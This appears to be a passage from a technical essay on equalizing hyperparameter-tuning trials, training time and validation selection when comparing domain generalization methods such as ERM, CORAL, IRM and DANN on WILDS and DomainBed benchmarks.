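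$$\hat V_n=\sum_{i=1}^{B}v_{(i)}\left[\left(\frac iB\right)^n-\left(\frac{i-1}B\right)^n\right].$$

The bracket is the probability that $v_{(i)}$ is the largest of $n$ draws from the finished trials. If four finished trials scored 60, 62, 63 and 67, the weights for $n=2$ are 1/16, 3/16, 5/16 and 7/16, and the estimate is 64.4.

These draws are with replacement, so the same trial can come up twice. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, pointed out that this biases the estimate downwards. The example makes it easy to see why. For $n=4$ the formula gives 65.7, although the best of the four trials scored 67, because four draws with replacement miss the best trial 32% of the time. Averaging the best score over all sets of $n$ different trials removes the bias:

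$$\tilde V_n=\sum_{i=n}^{B}v_{(i)}\,\frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom Bn}.$$

This gives 64.8 for $n=2$ and 67 for $n=4$.

The unbiased version isn't clearly better. In a 2021 follow-up, Dodge and colleagues found that it had the highest variance of three estimators, and that the two biased ones led to fewer wrong conclusions about which of two models was better. At $n=B$, the unbiased estimate depends entirely on the best run. Running more trials than the largest budget on the plot is a sensible precaution with either version.

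Both formulas assume random search. Grid points are not independent draws from a distribution, so the curve has no clear meaning for a grid search. The curve also describes only validation scores. Researchers can therefore draw it without using the WILDS test set, but a method with the higher curve on Camelyon17's validation hospital can still do worse on the test hospital.

### The tuning behind the 2021 WILDS baselines

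In 2021, Koh and colleagues reused ERM's settings for CORAL, IRM and Group DRO. They also tried three penalty weights for CORAL (0.1, 1 and 10) and four for IRM (1, 10, 100 and 1,000). They kept Group DRO's default step size of 0.01, so it had no tuning trials of its own. ERM had nine trials on each of iWildCam and Camelyon17.

How much this favors ERM depends on how well its settings suit the other methods. If they don't transfer at all, so that the best learning rate for ERM is no better than a random one for CORAL, ERM has the nine-trial multiplier of 1.49, compared with 0.85 for CORAL, 1.03 for IRM and zero for Group DRO. If good settings transfer perfectly, every method benefits from ERM's nine trials, and CORAL and IRM get a few more.

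Whether ERM's learning rate suits CORAL probably depends on the penalty weight. With a small weight, CORAL is nearly ERM, so the same learning rate should work, but with a large one, the gradients come mostly from the penalty and there is little reason to expect it to. Overall, the comparison is most likely biased towards ERM, and Group DRO is the method most likely to be disadvantaged.

This matters most where ERM's lead was small. On FMoW, for example, ERM led CORAL by only 0.6 points, so a few more tuning trials could plausibly have changed the result. More trials would not have closed IRM's gap on RxRx1, though a poor learning rate for IRM might have contributed to it. CORAL's lead on iWildCam looks slightly more impressive because CORAL achieved it with settings chosen for ERM.

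The grids may also have been too narrow. On Camelyon17, the search selected the lowest available penalty weight for both CORAL (0.1) and IRM (1), so an even lower weight might have worked better. The usual remedy is to extend the grid and search again.

A later result for CORAL on OGB-MolPCBA suggests how far a 2021 score can be from what a method can do. CORAL scored 17.9% in 2021, 9.3 points behind ERM. In the WILDS 2.0 experiments, where Sagawa and colleagues tuned CORAL separately, it scored 26.6% and was 1.7 points behind. Tuning can't explain the whole improvement, because the newer CORAL also learned from unlabelled molecules, used much larger batches, and compared labelled with unlabelled data instead of comparing one scaffold with another. Still, the newer score shows that 17.9% is not the best CORAL can do on this dataset.

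### Protocols with equal trials

For WILDS 2.0, Sagawa and colleagues gave every method ten random configurations on every dataset and chose among them by the same rule as in 2021. Two methods, SwAV for images and masked language modelling for text (which trains a network to fill in hidden words), have a separate pretraining stage. They left this stage at default settings because tuning it would have taken too much compute, and used the ten trials to tune the training that followed. SwAV was therefore only partly tuned, which makes its 91.4% on Camelyon17 more impressive and its failure to beat ERM on iWildCam and PovertyMap less conclusive.

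*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020), which introduced DomainBed, used 20 random configurations for each algorithm and test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran the entire study three times, with new configurations, starting weights and data splits each time. This meant 240 configurations per algorithm for PACS, which has four domains, and 45,900 trained networks across the whole study.

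The repeats are the most valuable part of this protocol. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz wanted to know whether one method beat another only because its random search had been lucky, and the error bars in their tables include the variation between searches. The standard deviations in the WILDS tables leave out this variation because they come from replicates of one chosen configuration. In the earlier example, three repeats would cut the search's contribution from 1.8 points to about 1.0.

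The *Leaderboard* for GOOD, a benchmark for graph data such as molecules, now shows results from rerunning its methods with larger hyperparameter search spaces. Each configuration is judged by its average over three runs, and each test score is based on ten runs. The maintainers publish the search ranges and the chosen values. On GOOD-PCBA, under a shift between molecular scaffolds that changes the inputs, all nine methods score between 16.3% and 17.2%, with ERM near the top at 17.1%.

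Even generous tuning can leave results noisy or missing. On GOOD-Motif, a set of synthetic graphs, Mixup leads ERM by 5.9 points in one setting (69.7% against 63.8%). But ERM's standard deviation there is 10.4 points, so even with ten runs each, the lead is about 1.6 standard errors. In one setting of GOOD-HIV, the maintainers print a dash instead of a result for IRM because the model underfitted.

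Judging configurations by three runs instead of one has a price, since the same compute then covers a third as many configurations. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the configurations' true validation scores, $\tau$ the standard deviation that seeds add to a single run, and $r$ the number of runs per configuration. The expected gain over an average configuration is then

$$\frac{c_n\,s^2}{\sqrt{s^2+\tau^2/r}}.$$

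For example, with a budget of 30 runs, $s=2$ points and 2 points of seed noise, trying 30 configurations once each gains 2.9 points, and trying 10 configurations three times each gains 2.7. With 4 points of seed noise, the gains are 1.8 and 2.0. Averaging over seeds therefore gives the larger gain only when the seed noise is clearly larger than the differences between configurations (about 1.4 times as large in this example). On Camelyon17, ERM's validation accuracy varied by 3.1 points between seeds, so the seed noise could well be that large.

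*Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* (2023) tuned each method over ten configurations, training each configuration once on iWildCam and Camelyon17 and five times on another dataset. The number of configurations was the same, but tuning on the other dataset took five times as many training runs. A paper should therefore state both the number of configurations and the number of training runs.

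### The search space is part of the budget

Two searches with the same number of trials can try very different hyperparameter values. *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) tests a method that reduces a penalty without letting the training loss rise, and reports a search on WILDS with the same budget that Koh and colleagues used. For Camelyon17, the chosen learning rate was 0.005, which was not among the three values in the original ERM grid. The batch size was 60 instead of 32, and it was also larger than the original on three of the other four datasets. These choices are all proper, but an ERM score from the original grid does not reflect any gains ERM might have made from the same settings.

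A search range can exclude good values. In the July 2020 version of the DomainBed paper, the table of search ranges lists 0.1 to 10 for Group DRO's step size $\eta$, which leaves out the default of 0.01. The code example in the same paper uses 0.001 to 0.1 instead. The difference has a large effect because $\eta$ is in the exponent of the weight update. If one domain's loss is 0.5 higher than another's, its relative weight grows by 0.5% per step at $\eta=0.01$ and by a factor of 148 at $\eta=10$. With $\eta=10$, the method trains almost entirely on the current worst domain. Mixup's listed range, from 1 to 10,000, also leaves out its default of 0.2. These ranges may just be misprints, but if Group DRO was searched between 0.1 and 10, its 20 trials were much less useful than ERM's.

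Even a reasonable search range can favor one method. WILDS 2.0 centered every method's learning rate range on the WILDS 1.0 values, adjusted for batch size, and those values had mostly come from tuning ERM. The range extended a factor of ten in both directions, so ERM's advantage was much smaller than in 2021.

**Number of dimensions.** Each added hyperparameter spreads the same trials more thinly. This is what the ten trials had to cover in WILDS 2.0:

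| Method | Hyperparameters varied in the search |
|---|---|
| ERM | Learning rate |
| SwAV, masked language modelling | Learning rate after pretraining |
| Noisy Student | Learning rate, ratio of unlabelled to labelled data |
| CORAL | Learning rate, data ratio, penalty weight |
| Pseudo-Label, FixMatch | Learning rate, data ratio, confidence threshold |
| DANN | Two learning rates, data ratio, penalty weight |

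(DANN trains a second network to recognize from the features whether an example is labelled or unlabelled, while the main network learns features that make this difficult.)

Ten trials cover three hyperparameters much more thinly than one, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the best learning rate is in the middle of a range that extends a factor of ten in each direction, and we spread trials evenly on a logarithmic scale. The closest of ten trials will typically miss the best value by a factor of about 1.2. With three such hyperparameters, the trial that comes closest on all three will typically be off by a factor of about 2.5 on at least one of them. Getting within 1.2 on all three would take nearly a thousand trials.

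That is a worst case, because usually only one or two hyperparameters matter much. Random search works better than a grid when this happens. The grid for ERM on Camelyon17 had nine runs but only three learning rates. If regularization had hardly mattered, six of those runs would have been nearly wasted, whereas nine random configurations would have tested nine learning rates.

IRM with a penalty weight of zero is the same as ERM, except for any difference in how the code samples minibatches. A search for IRM that includes zero and has enough trials should therefore find a validation score at least as good as ERM's, within seed noise. Neither DomainBed nor WILDS in 2021 included zero in the search, since DomainBed's range for IRM was 0.1 to 100,000 and the lowest value in the WILDS grid was 1.

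Choi, Shallue and colleagues (2019) made the same point about optimizers, the algorithms that update a network's weights, in *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning*. Some optimizers contain others as special cases. For example, Adam behaves much like the older momentum method when one of its constants, usually left at its default, is very large. When Choi and colleagues tuned all the hyperparameters, the more general optimizers never did worse than their special cases. An earlier study had found that Adam did worse. They reproduced that result when they tuned only the learning rate, but the difference disappeared when they tuned more hyperparameters. They concluded that the search space may be the single most important factor in such rankings.

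When a results table shows IRM far below ERM, the penalty can't be the whole explanation, because the search could have turned it off if the range had included a penalty weight of zero. Either the range was wrong, there were too few trials, or the penalty helped on the validation domains but hurt on the test domains. Adding zero to the range is an easy way to rule out the first explanation. If a random search has a one-in-four chance of picking zero on each trial, ten trials will include it at least once with 94% probability. The selected IRM model will sometimes be identical to ERM, and the paper should report how often that happened.

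### Methods with more hyperparameters

Twenty trials cover ERM's hyperparameter space more thoroughly than DANN's, because DANN has at least five hyperparameters in DomainBed that ERM lacks. Supporters of methods like DANN can reasonably object that giving every method the same number of trials puts more complex methods at a disadvantage. A method's best settings might outperform ERM's, and the method might lose only because the search doesn't find them in 20 trials.

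The usual reply is that the amount of tuning a method needs is a property of the method. A hospital that wants to use DANN has to tune it too, and if DANN takes 200 trials to beat ERM, the hospital needs to know that. Sivaprasad, Mai and colleagues (2020) made a similar argument in *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning*. They compared optimizers by their expected performance under random search at different budgets, and found Adam the most practical choice, particularly when the budget was small.

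That result also shows that a method with more hyperparameters doesn't necessarily need more tuning. Adam has more than plain gradient descent, but its defaults work on so many tasks that people can often tune the learning rate alone. Developers of a domain generalization method could likewise fix most of its hyperparameters at values that worked elsewhere and search over only one or two. Those defaults need to come from other datasets. If the developers found them on Camelyon17, the runs used to find them should count toward the Camelyon17 budget.

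I find the reply convincing for anyone choosing a method to use, but less so for a researcher asking whether matching features across hospitals can help at all. That question is about the method's optimum, and a 20-trial search may provide little evidence about it. Choi and colleagues tuned generously and found that the general methods never underperformed, while Sivaprasad and colleagues varied the budget and found that ease of tuning mattered a lot. These results are compatible because they describe different parts of the curve relating performance to tuning budget. Publishing the whole curve of expected validation performance for each method serves both kinds of reader, provided that it extends far enough for the methods that are harder to tune to level off.

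Giving each method the same number of trials can also give them very different amounts of compute, since one DANN run may take much longer than one ERM run. Measuring the budget in GPU-hours avoids this.

### Copied baseline scores

Many papers tune their own method but copy the ERM results from an earlier paper, because rerunning baselines is a lot of work. Sagawa and colleagues ran more than 600 experiments for WILDS 2.0. But the copied results depend on the earlier paper's number of trials, hyperparameter ranges and selection rule, which rarely match those used for the new method.

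Results for the same method can differ a lot between papers. On the DomainNet task of going from photographs to sketches, Sagawa and colleagues got 36.1% with Pseudo-Label, while Zhang and colleagues had reported 40.6%. Sagawa and colleagues believe the difference comes from hyperparameter tuning. With FixMatch they got 50.2%, against 45.3% in the earlier paper, and stronger augmentation of the labelled images explains only 0.9 points of that 4.9-point difference. A new method that scored 38% would beat Pseudo-Label only if its developers compared it with the lower of the two published results.

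ERM scores are no safer to copy. Irie and colleagues improved the FMoW baseline by a fairly large margin with minor hyperparameter changes. Copying the older score would credit a new method with an improvement that ordinary training can also achieve.

Copying a baseline's reported score is acceptable when the new method goes through the same hyperparameter search, which is possible only if that search was published. Koh and colleagues published theirs for WILDS. In *Model-Based Domain Generalization* (2021), Robey and colleagues used that search for Camelyon17, with the same three learning rates. They selected the best setting on the validation hospital and ran it ten times. Matching the search still isn't enough if the batch size, augmentation or number of epochs has changed. If the earlier search is unpublished, the only way to equalize the budgets is to rerun the baseline.

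Teams usually try several versions of a new method on the benchmark while developing it, and the runs for abandoned versions never appear in any protocol. If a team tried five versions with ten configurations each and published the best, its method had 50 trials and a multiplier of 2.25, while an ERM baseline with ten trials had 1.54. In the example from the start, this gives the new method an advantage of 0.7 points, about the same as forty trials against nine. A team can avoid the problem by developing the method on other datasets. Otherwise, it can log every run, including those for abandoned versions, and give ERM the same total.

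## Giving every method the same training time

If one run of a new method takes as long as two runs of ERM, giving each method twenty trials gives the new method twice as much training time. To correct for this, researchers must first choose how to measure training, and a method can have an advantage over ERM on one measure and a disadvantage on another.

### Five ways to measure training

The simplest measure of training time is the epoch, one pass through the labelled training data. The others are gradient steps (updates of the weights), examples seen (labelled and unlabelled, counting repeats), GPU-hours and wall-clock time. Each leaves some kind of work uncounted, so holding that measure equal favors methods that do a lot of the uncounted work.

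| Held equal | Methods it favors | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Epochs | Those that also train on unlabelled data or make several passes per batch | Only labelled examples count |
| Gradient steps | Those with large batches or expensive steps | A step counts once, however long it takes |
| Examples seen | Those with costly penalties or several backward passes over one batch | The work per example doesn't count |
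| GPU-hours | Those with well-optimized code | Slow code looks the same as a slow method |
| Wall-clock time | Those that run well on many GPUs at once | Extra GPUs are free unless everyone has the same number |

ERM has cheap steps and no unlabelled data, so the first three measures tend to put it at a disadvantage.

In the WILDS 2.0 experiments on Camelyon17, comparing training time by epochs, updates or examples gives very different results. Sagawa and colleagues trained ERM for ten epochs with a batch size of 168, or about 18,000 updates and 3.0 million examples. They trained CORAL for five epochs when it used three unlabelled patches for every labelled one. Each batch of 168 then held 42 labelled patches, so five epochs took 36,000 batches, and the code updated the weights after every fourth batch. CORAL therefore got half as many epochs and updates (9,000) as ERM but processed twice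 as many examples (6.0 million).

GPU-hours and wall-clock time are equivalent if every method runs on the same machine, but otherwise they can differ a lot. In WILDS 2.0, SwAV pretraining and masked language modelling each took about three days, but SwAV used four GPUs (about 288 GPU-hours) and masked language modelling used one (about 72 GPU-hours).

### Why some runs cost more

**IRM.** The penalty is a squared gradient, so training on it means differentiating a gradient. This would be expensive for a gradient with respect to all the network's weights, but for the single dummy multiplier $w$ it is cheap. Take cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, and let $z_k$ be the network's output for class $k$, $p_k$ the predicted probability and $y$ the true class. Then

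$$\frac{d}{dw}\,\ell(wz,y)\Big|_{w=1}=\sum_k p_kz_k-z_y.$$

Everything on the right is available after the normal forward pass, and one backward pass can handle both the loss and the penalty. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) reports that 100 epochs on 10,000 images from Colored MNIST, a dataset of tinted handwritten digits, took 8.3 minutes with ERM and 9.8 with IRM, an increase of 18%.

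CORAL computes a covariance matrix for every domain in the batch. ResNet-50, the default network for iWildCam, has 2,048 features, so each matrix has 4.2 million entries. The time needed to compute the penalty depends on the number of features, not on the network's depth, so it increases the run time of a shallow network by a larger proportion.

**Fish.** *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (Shi et al., 2021) introduces Fish, an approximate way to reward a model when the gradients from different domains point in similar directions. Optimizing this reward directly requires second derivatives with respect to all the weights, which can take too much computation to be practical. Fish instead copies the model and makes $S$ ordinary updates to the copy, each on a minibatch from one domain. It then moves the original model part of the way toward the copy. One step of Fish therefore takes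 $S$ forward and backward passes. If Fish with $S=3$ and ERM both got 10,000 steps, Fish would train on three times as many minibatches. Per minibatch, though, it should take only slightly longer than ERM.

*Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk*, by Ozan Sener and Vladlen Koltun, introduces SDG, a method that needs a separate backward pass for every domain in the batch, while ordinary CORAL needs only one. With CORAL's penalty, SDG took 1.6 times as long per epoch as ordinary CORAL on iWildCam, 3.8 times as long on Camelyon17 and 4.6 times as long on FMoW.

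In WILDS 2.0, the hyperparameter search for most methods that use unlabelled data included ratios of 3, 7 and 15 unlabelled examples per labelled one. At the highest ratio, one pass through the labelled data processes 16 times as many examples as an ERM epoch. FixMatch also needs an extra forward pass to label the lightly altered images.

**Repeated training.** Each of Noisy Student's models trains until it converges before it labels data for the next one. Sagawa and colleagues used a first model, the teacher, and then two students in succession, so each final model depended on three training runs. If each student used twice as much compute as ERM, which was the general allowance for methods with unlabelled data, the total was about five times the cost of an ERM run. (They reused their ERM models as the first teachers, so they didn't pay for that part again.)

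SwAV pretraining took 288 GPU-hours before any training on labelled data, while algorithms without separate pretraining took less than a day on one V100 GPU. However, every later trial and replicate can start from the same pretrained network, so the pretraining time per run falls as the number of runs rises.

### Measured run times

Few papers report run times for ERM and another method on the same WILDS dataset. *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization* (2025) reports them for ERM and SET-COVER, which predicts a set of possible labels instead of a single one. *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2023) reports them for ERM, FeAT and Bonsai. The last two train the network in several rounds so it learns a wider range of features. The table also includes the IRM result from Colored MNIST.

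| Method | Dataset | ERM | Method | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRM | Colored MNIST | 8.3 min | 9.8 min | 1.18 |
| SET-COVER | Camelyon17 | 98 min | 133 min | 1.36 |
| SET-COVER | FMoW | 45 min | 56 min | 1.24 |
| SET-COVER | iWildCam | 46 min | 58 min | 1.26 |
| SET-COVER | Amazon | 12 min | 15 min | 1.25 |
| FeAT | Camelyon17 | 56 min | 101 min | 1.80 |
| FeAT | CivilComments | 24.2 h | 28.2 h | 1.16 |
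| Bonsai | Camelyon17 | 56 min | 215 min | 3.82 |
| Bonsai | CivilComments | 24.2 h | 58.5 h | 2.41 |

Absolute times are not comparable between papers. ERM took 98 minutes on Camelyon17 in one paper and 56 in another, presumably because the hardware or number of epochs differed. A method's ratio can also change a lot between datasets, as FeAT's does, so researchers need to time each method on each dataset.

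Training times are also noisy. ERM's 56-minute time has a standard deviation of 8 minutes, or 15%, so a difference of a few percent between two methods would mean little.

### How WILDS 2.0 set the length of training

Sagawa and colleagues started from the epoch counts in WILDS 1.0 and raised some of them, partly because the best configuration had not converged on the validation set. For methods that use unlabelled data, they reduced the number of epochs as the ratio of unlabelled to labelled examples rose, so that these methods would get about twice as much compute as ERM at any ratio.

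Let $E_r$ be the number of epochs at a ratio of $r$ to 1, and $E_{\text{ERM}}$ the number for ERM. The number of examples a method sees, relative to ERM, is then

$$\frac{(r+1)\,E_r}{E_{\text{ERM}}}.$$

On FMoW, ERM had 60 epochs and the other methods had 30, 15 or 8, depending on the ratio. By the formula, these come to 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1 times ERM's training, as intended. Rounding to whole epochs made the difference larger on datasets with few epochs. On Camelyon17, where ERM had ten epochs, two epochs at a ratio of 15 to 1 come to 3.2 times ERM's training. On Amazon, where ERM had three, one epoch at the same ratio comes to 5.3 times ERM's training.

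This procedure roughly equalizes the number of batches among methods that train on labelled and unlabelled data together, at least on datasets with many epochs. It doesn't equalize their training with ERM's, and it doesn't count SwAV's pretraining or FixMatch's extra forward pass. It also doesn't equalize training hours, because the experiments ran on six types of GPU that differ considerably in speed.

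Because ERM got less compute, its wins are more convincing. On Amazon, for example, CORAL, DANN and Pseudo-Label all scored below ERM despite seeing at least 2.7 times as many examples. The successes of Noisy Student and SwAV on Camelyon17 and FMoW are less convincing, because these were two of the most compute-intensive methods. The study's 600-odd experiments took an estimated 7,000 hours on V100 GPUs, or just under 12 hours each on average. One SwAV pretraining run therefore used about as much compute as 25 average experiments. Sagawa and colleagues didn't report an ERM baseline with that much compute, so it is unclear how much of SwAV's lead more ERM training would have removed.

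Training every method until it converges is a reasonable alternative to equal compute. It shows what each method can achieve without a time limit and avoids stopping slow methods too soon. Sagawa and colleagues trained ERM to convergence on the additional labelled iWildCam images, which took twice as many epochs as planned. But validation scores on new domains are noisy, so deciding whether a run has converged takes judgement, and researchers may be more patient with their own method than with the baseline.

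### Converting GPU-hours into trials

A budget in GPU-hours accounts for expensive runs and extensive tuning together. Suppose each method gets $B$ GPU-hours, one run costs $c$, and researchers reserve enough for $R$ replicates of the chosen configuration. The number of tuning trials is then

$$\frac{B-Rc}{c}=\frac Bc-R,$$

rounded down. Here are some invented figures for ten replicates:

| Cost per run | Trials with 300 GPU-hours | Trials with 100 GPU-hours |
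|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 90 | 23 |
| 3.6 hours | 73 | 17 |
| 7.5 hours | 30 | 3 |

If ERM takes 3 hours, the second row represents a method with about IRM's measured overhead, and the third represents one close to Bonsai on CivilComments. With 300 GPU-hours, the slowest method still gets a reasonable search, and under the assumptions of the earlier tuning example, it loses only about 0.4 points from running 60 fewer trials. With 100 GPU-hours, it gets just three trials and loses about 1.1 points. Equal GPU-hours therefore disadvantage slow methods most when the budget is small.

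For methods with a pretraining stage, pretraining also takes a fixed time $F$, which leaves $(B-F)/c-R$ trials. With a budget of 300 GPU-hours, SwAV's pretraining would leave 12 GPU-hours, enough for only four 3-hour runs, which is too few even for the ten replicates.

If a single trial requires several runs, for example because it leaves out each training domain in turn, its cost rises accordingly.

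The formula takes the time per run as given, but researchers can also choose how long each run lasts. Setting the run length separately for each method seems fairer than imposing the same time limit on every run, because a method that converges slowly can then have fewer, longer runs within the same total time. Researchers should choose the run lengths without looking at test scores and count any pilot runs toward the total.

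### AlgoPerf and time to a target

Researchers who compare optimizers have dealt with the same problem on a larger scale. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (Dahl, Schneider et al., 2023) introduced AlgoPerf, a benchmark from a working group of the industry consortium MLCommons. It measures how long a training algorithm takes to reach a fixed validation score on fixed hardware. Each task, or workload, has a dataset, a network, a target score and a time limit.

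AlgoPerf has two sets of tuning rules. Under external tuning, entrants supply a search space, or a list of configurations, that must be the same for every workload. The organizers try several configurations from it on each workload and record the time of the fastest run. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (2025), an analysis of the first competition, explains that the final time is the median of the best times from five such studies, which reduces the effect of a lucky search. Under self-tuning, entrants supply a single configuration for all workloads, with only the batch size allowed to differ. The time limit is 1.5 times as long, but any time the algorithm spends trying out settings during training counts.

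To combine the workloads, let $\rho_s(\tau)$ be the share of them on which submission $s$ reaches the target within $\tau$ times the fastest submission's time. The score is the normalized area under this curve:

$$\frac{1}{\tau_{\max}-1}\int_1^{\tau_{\max}}\rho_s(\tau)\,d\tau.$$

For example, suppose there are two workloads and $\tau_{\max}$ is 4. A submission is fastest on the first workload but takes 1.5 times as long as the winner on the second. Its curve is at 0.5 until $\tau=1.5$ and at 1 after that, so it scores 0.92. If it never reached the target on the second workload, it would score 0.5.

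Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues (2026) report the latest results in *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*. They ran 13 self-tuning submissions on nine workloads, using four A100 GPUs for each run. The winner, a version of the optimizer Schedule-Free AdamW, reached the target on only six of the nine workloads.

Fixing the hardware and counting tuning time are easy to apply to domain generalization. So is the self-tuning rule, which would suit someone who wants to train a model for a new hospital but can't run a hyperparameter search. For instance, the rule could require a single penalty weight for all ten WILDS datasets.

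Timing how long each method takes to reach a target score works less well on WILDS. Using a target score at Camelyon17's test hospital would amount to oracle selection, so the target would have to be a score on the OOD validation set. A method that reaches that score quickly may still do badly at the test hospital.

The target is also hard to set. ERM's 2021 validation accuracy on Camelyon17 averaged 84.9%, with a standard deviation of 3.1 points. If the scores are roughly normal, about half of its runs would never reach 85%, but more than nine in ten would reach 80%. Validation scores on new domains can also fluctuate during a run, so one lucky evaluation could count as reaching the target.

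AlgoPerf's rankings are sensitive to the target even without a domain shift. When Kasimbeg and colleagues made every target 12% easier, the Muon optimizer rose from sixth place to first. Easing targets by the same percentage can also reduce training time by very different amounts on different workloads. With targets 10% easier, a baseline optimizer reached one target in about 5% of the original time and another in about 75%.

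For WILDS, then, it makes more sense to fix the time and compare scores than to fix a score and compare times.

### Hardware, code and data loading

Even on one machine, wall-clock time depends on how well somebody wrote the code. Muon performs extra matrix operations at every update. In the simplest PyTorch version, each GPU repeats all of them, while a faster version divides them among the GPUs. Kasimbeg and colleagues found that the faster version raised Muon's AlgoPerf score from 0.297 to 0.314 with one set of hyperparameters and from 0.383 to 0.423 with another. (Changing the hyperparameters mattered more, since the faster version scored 0.109 higher with the better set.)

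The effect can be much larger for domain generalization penalties. The method proposed in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* uses a measure of statistical dependence that is slow to compute exactly. Training took 33.2 minutes with the exact computation (4.0 times as long as ERM) and 10.9 minutes (1.3 times as long) with an approximation that the paper describes as having a negligible effect on accuracy. A comparison using the exact version would have made the method look much slower than it needs to be.

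*Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization* does not directly compare SET-COVER's run time with those of several baselines because their implementations came from DomainBed, which has its own speed optimizations.

Slow data loading can hide the extra computation a method needs. *Simple Domain Generalization Methods are Strong Baselines for Open Domain Generalization* (2023) reports times per epoch for three settings on one GPU. In two of them, ERM took about 6.4 seconds and CORAL took about 60% longer. In the third, ERM took 15.9 seconds and CORAL took only 5% longer, so the extra time fell from almost four seconds to less than one. The GPU may have been waiting for images in the third setting and computed CORAL's penalty in the meantime. If so, faster storage would increase the percentage gap between CORAL and ERM.

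Comparing methods at equal batch sizes also does not account for differences in memory use. On Camelyon17, FeAT used 52% of the available memory and ERM used 23%, so ERM could have run with a larger batch on the same GPU.

The simplest remedy is to run every method on the same number and type of GPUs, with no other jobs on the machine. Groups with mixed hardware can time a few hundred steps of each method on one idle machine, calculate how many steps fit into the allotted time, and then run that many steps on any of their machines. This also makes the experiment easier to repeat, because another group can use the same step counts on a faster machine.

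Profiling, or timing each part of the training code, helps to show whether the method itself is slow or just its implementation. In a profile of the dependence-based method on PACS, 42% of each epoch went to the forward pass, 28% to the dependence measure and 11% to the backward pass. Such profiles need checking, because GPU operations run in the background and a timer that doesn't wait for them to finish can assign their time to the wrong part. A backward pass usually takes longer than a forward pass, so the 11% may be a timing error, although it could also mean that part of the network was frozen.

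The most informative remedy is to plot each method's validation score against GPU-hours, including tuning time. Readers can then compare methods at their own compute budget and see whether a slow method was still improving when it reached the time limit. For test scores, researchers should choose one or a few budgets in advance.

### Does longer training close ERM's gaps?

If ERM takes less time per step than its competitors, equal training time would let it train for more steps. ERM++, by Teterwak and colleagues, is the best-known attempt to strengthen ERM by changing how it is trained. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (Napoli and Borin, 2026) summarizes its main finding as being that better starting weights, optimization and training procedures can make ERM substantially stronger and change how other methods rank against it. This finding is a good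 reason to distrust comparisons with a hastily trained ERM. However, ERM++ combines several changes, so its overall gain doesn't show what longer training would achieve alone.

The evidence from WILDS is no clearer. On Camelyon17, ERM without augmentation scored almost the same in WILDS 2.0, with ten epochs, as it had when Koh and colleagues trained it for five. But WILDS 2.0 used larger batches, so the number of updates fell from about 47,000 to 18,000. Whether ERM trained for longer in WILDS 2.0 therefore depends on whether training is measured in epochs or updates.

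A proper test would rerun ERM for two and four times as long with everything else the same. If the learning rate normally shrinks during training, its schedule has to cover the longer run too, since extra epochs at a tiny learning rate would change very little. I expect longer training to help most where ERM is still underfitting and least where its validation score peaks after an epoch or two.

If a method takes twice as long to train as ERM, researchers could also use the spare time to train a second ERM network and average the two networks' predictions. This baseline is hard to beat, but the pair would take twice as long to make predictions, which may matter to a hospital with many slides.

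### Has any WILDS comparison equalized wall-clock time?

In *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk*, Sener and Koltun report that they gave every method 20 random configurations and the same amount of wall-clock time, with fewer epochs for SDG because it is slower. However, they probably did not train the baselines afresh for this comparison. The time limit is severe for SDG, because on their hardware ordinary CORAL needed 95 minutes for five epochs of Camelyon17, and in that time CORAL with SDG would complete only one epoch and part of another.

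However, the results for ERM and ordinary CORAL match the 2021 WILDS results on six of the seven datasets, including the standard deviations. New searches and new seeds would almost never reproduce so many numbers exactly, so Sener and Koltun very likely copied these rows. They could still have given SDG the same run time as the 2021 number of epochs would take on their own machine. But if they copied the rows, ERM and CORAL kept their 2021 tuning and didn't get the 20 new configurations, so SDG's gains may partly reflect a better search.

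The two main WILDS papers don't equalize wall-clock time, and there appears to be no published WILDS comparison in which researchers clearly retrained ERM and its competitors for equal time.

Equal training time may also have lowered SDG's score on OGB-MolPCBA. CORAL with SDG scored 25.8%, well above ordinary CORAL's 17.9% but below ERM's 27.2%. Sener and Koltun think the reduced number of epochs is one reason for the remaining gap. They could check this by also running SDG for as many epochs as ERM. If it then beat ERM, the method would be better but too slow to show it in equal training time, and if it didn't, the lack of time would not explain the gap.

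## Choosing which validation domains select the model

Researchers who give every method equal trials and equal hours must still pick one of the trained models by its score on some labelled data. Which data they use can matter as much as the training method. On Camelyon17, ERM scored 65.8% at the test hospital when Koh and colleagues tuned it with patches from the training hospitals, and 70.3% when they tuned it with patches from a fourth hospital. Researchers who tuned ERM the first way and their own method the second could report a gain of several points from the selection data alone.

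### Four sources of validation data

Let $D$ be the set of $K$ training domains, and let $A_d(c;S)$ be the accuracy on validation examples from domain $d$ when a model trains with configuration $c$ on the domains in $S$. The four usual selection rules then score a configuration like this:

| Rule | Score of configuration $c$ | What a deployer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled: held-out examples of the training domains | $\sum_{d\in D} w_d\,A_d(c;D)$ | Nothing beyond the training data |
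| Separate OOD domain $v$ | $A_v(c;D)$ | Labels from at least one more domain, kept out of training |
| Leave-one-out: each training domain left out in turn | $\frac1K\sum_{d\in D}A_d(c;D\setminus d)$ | At least two training domains, and $K$ runs per configuration |
| Oracle: the test domain $t$ | $A_t(c;D)$ | Labels from the place of deployment |

Pooled validation requires the least from a deployer. A deployer with slides from three hospitals, for example, holds back a share of each hospital's patches and scores every model on the combined set. The weight $w_d$ is domain $d$'s share of that set, so hospitals that contribute more patches count for more. The rule assumes that the test data resemble the training data, which may not hold under a distribution shift.

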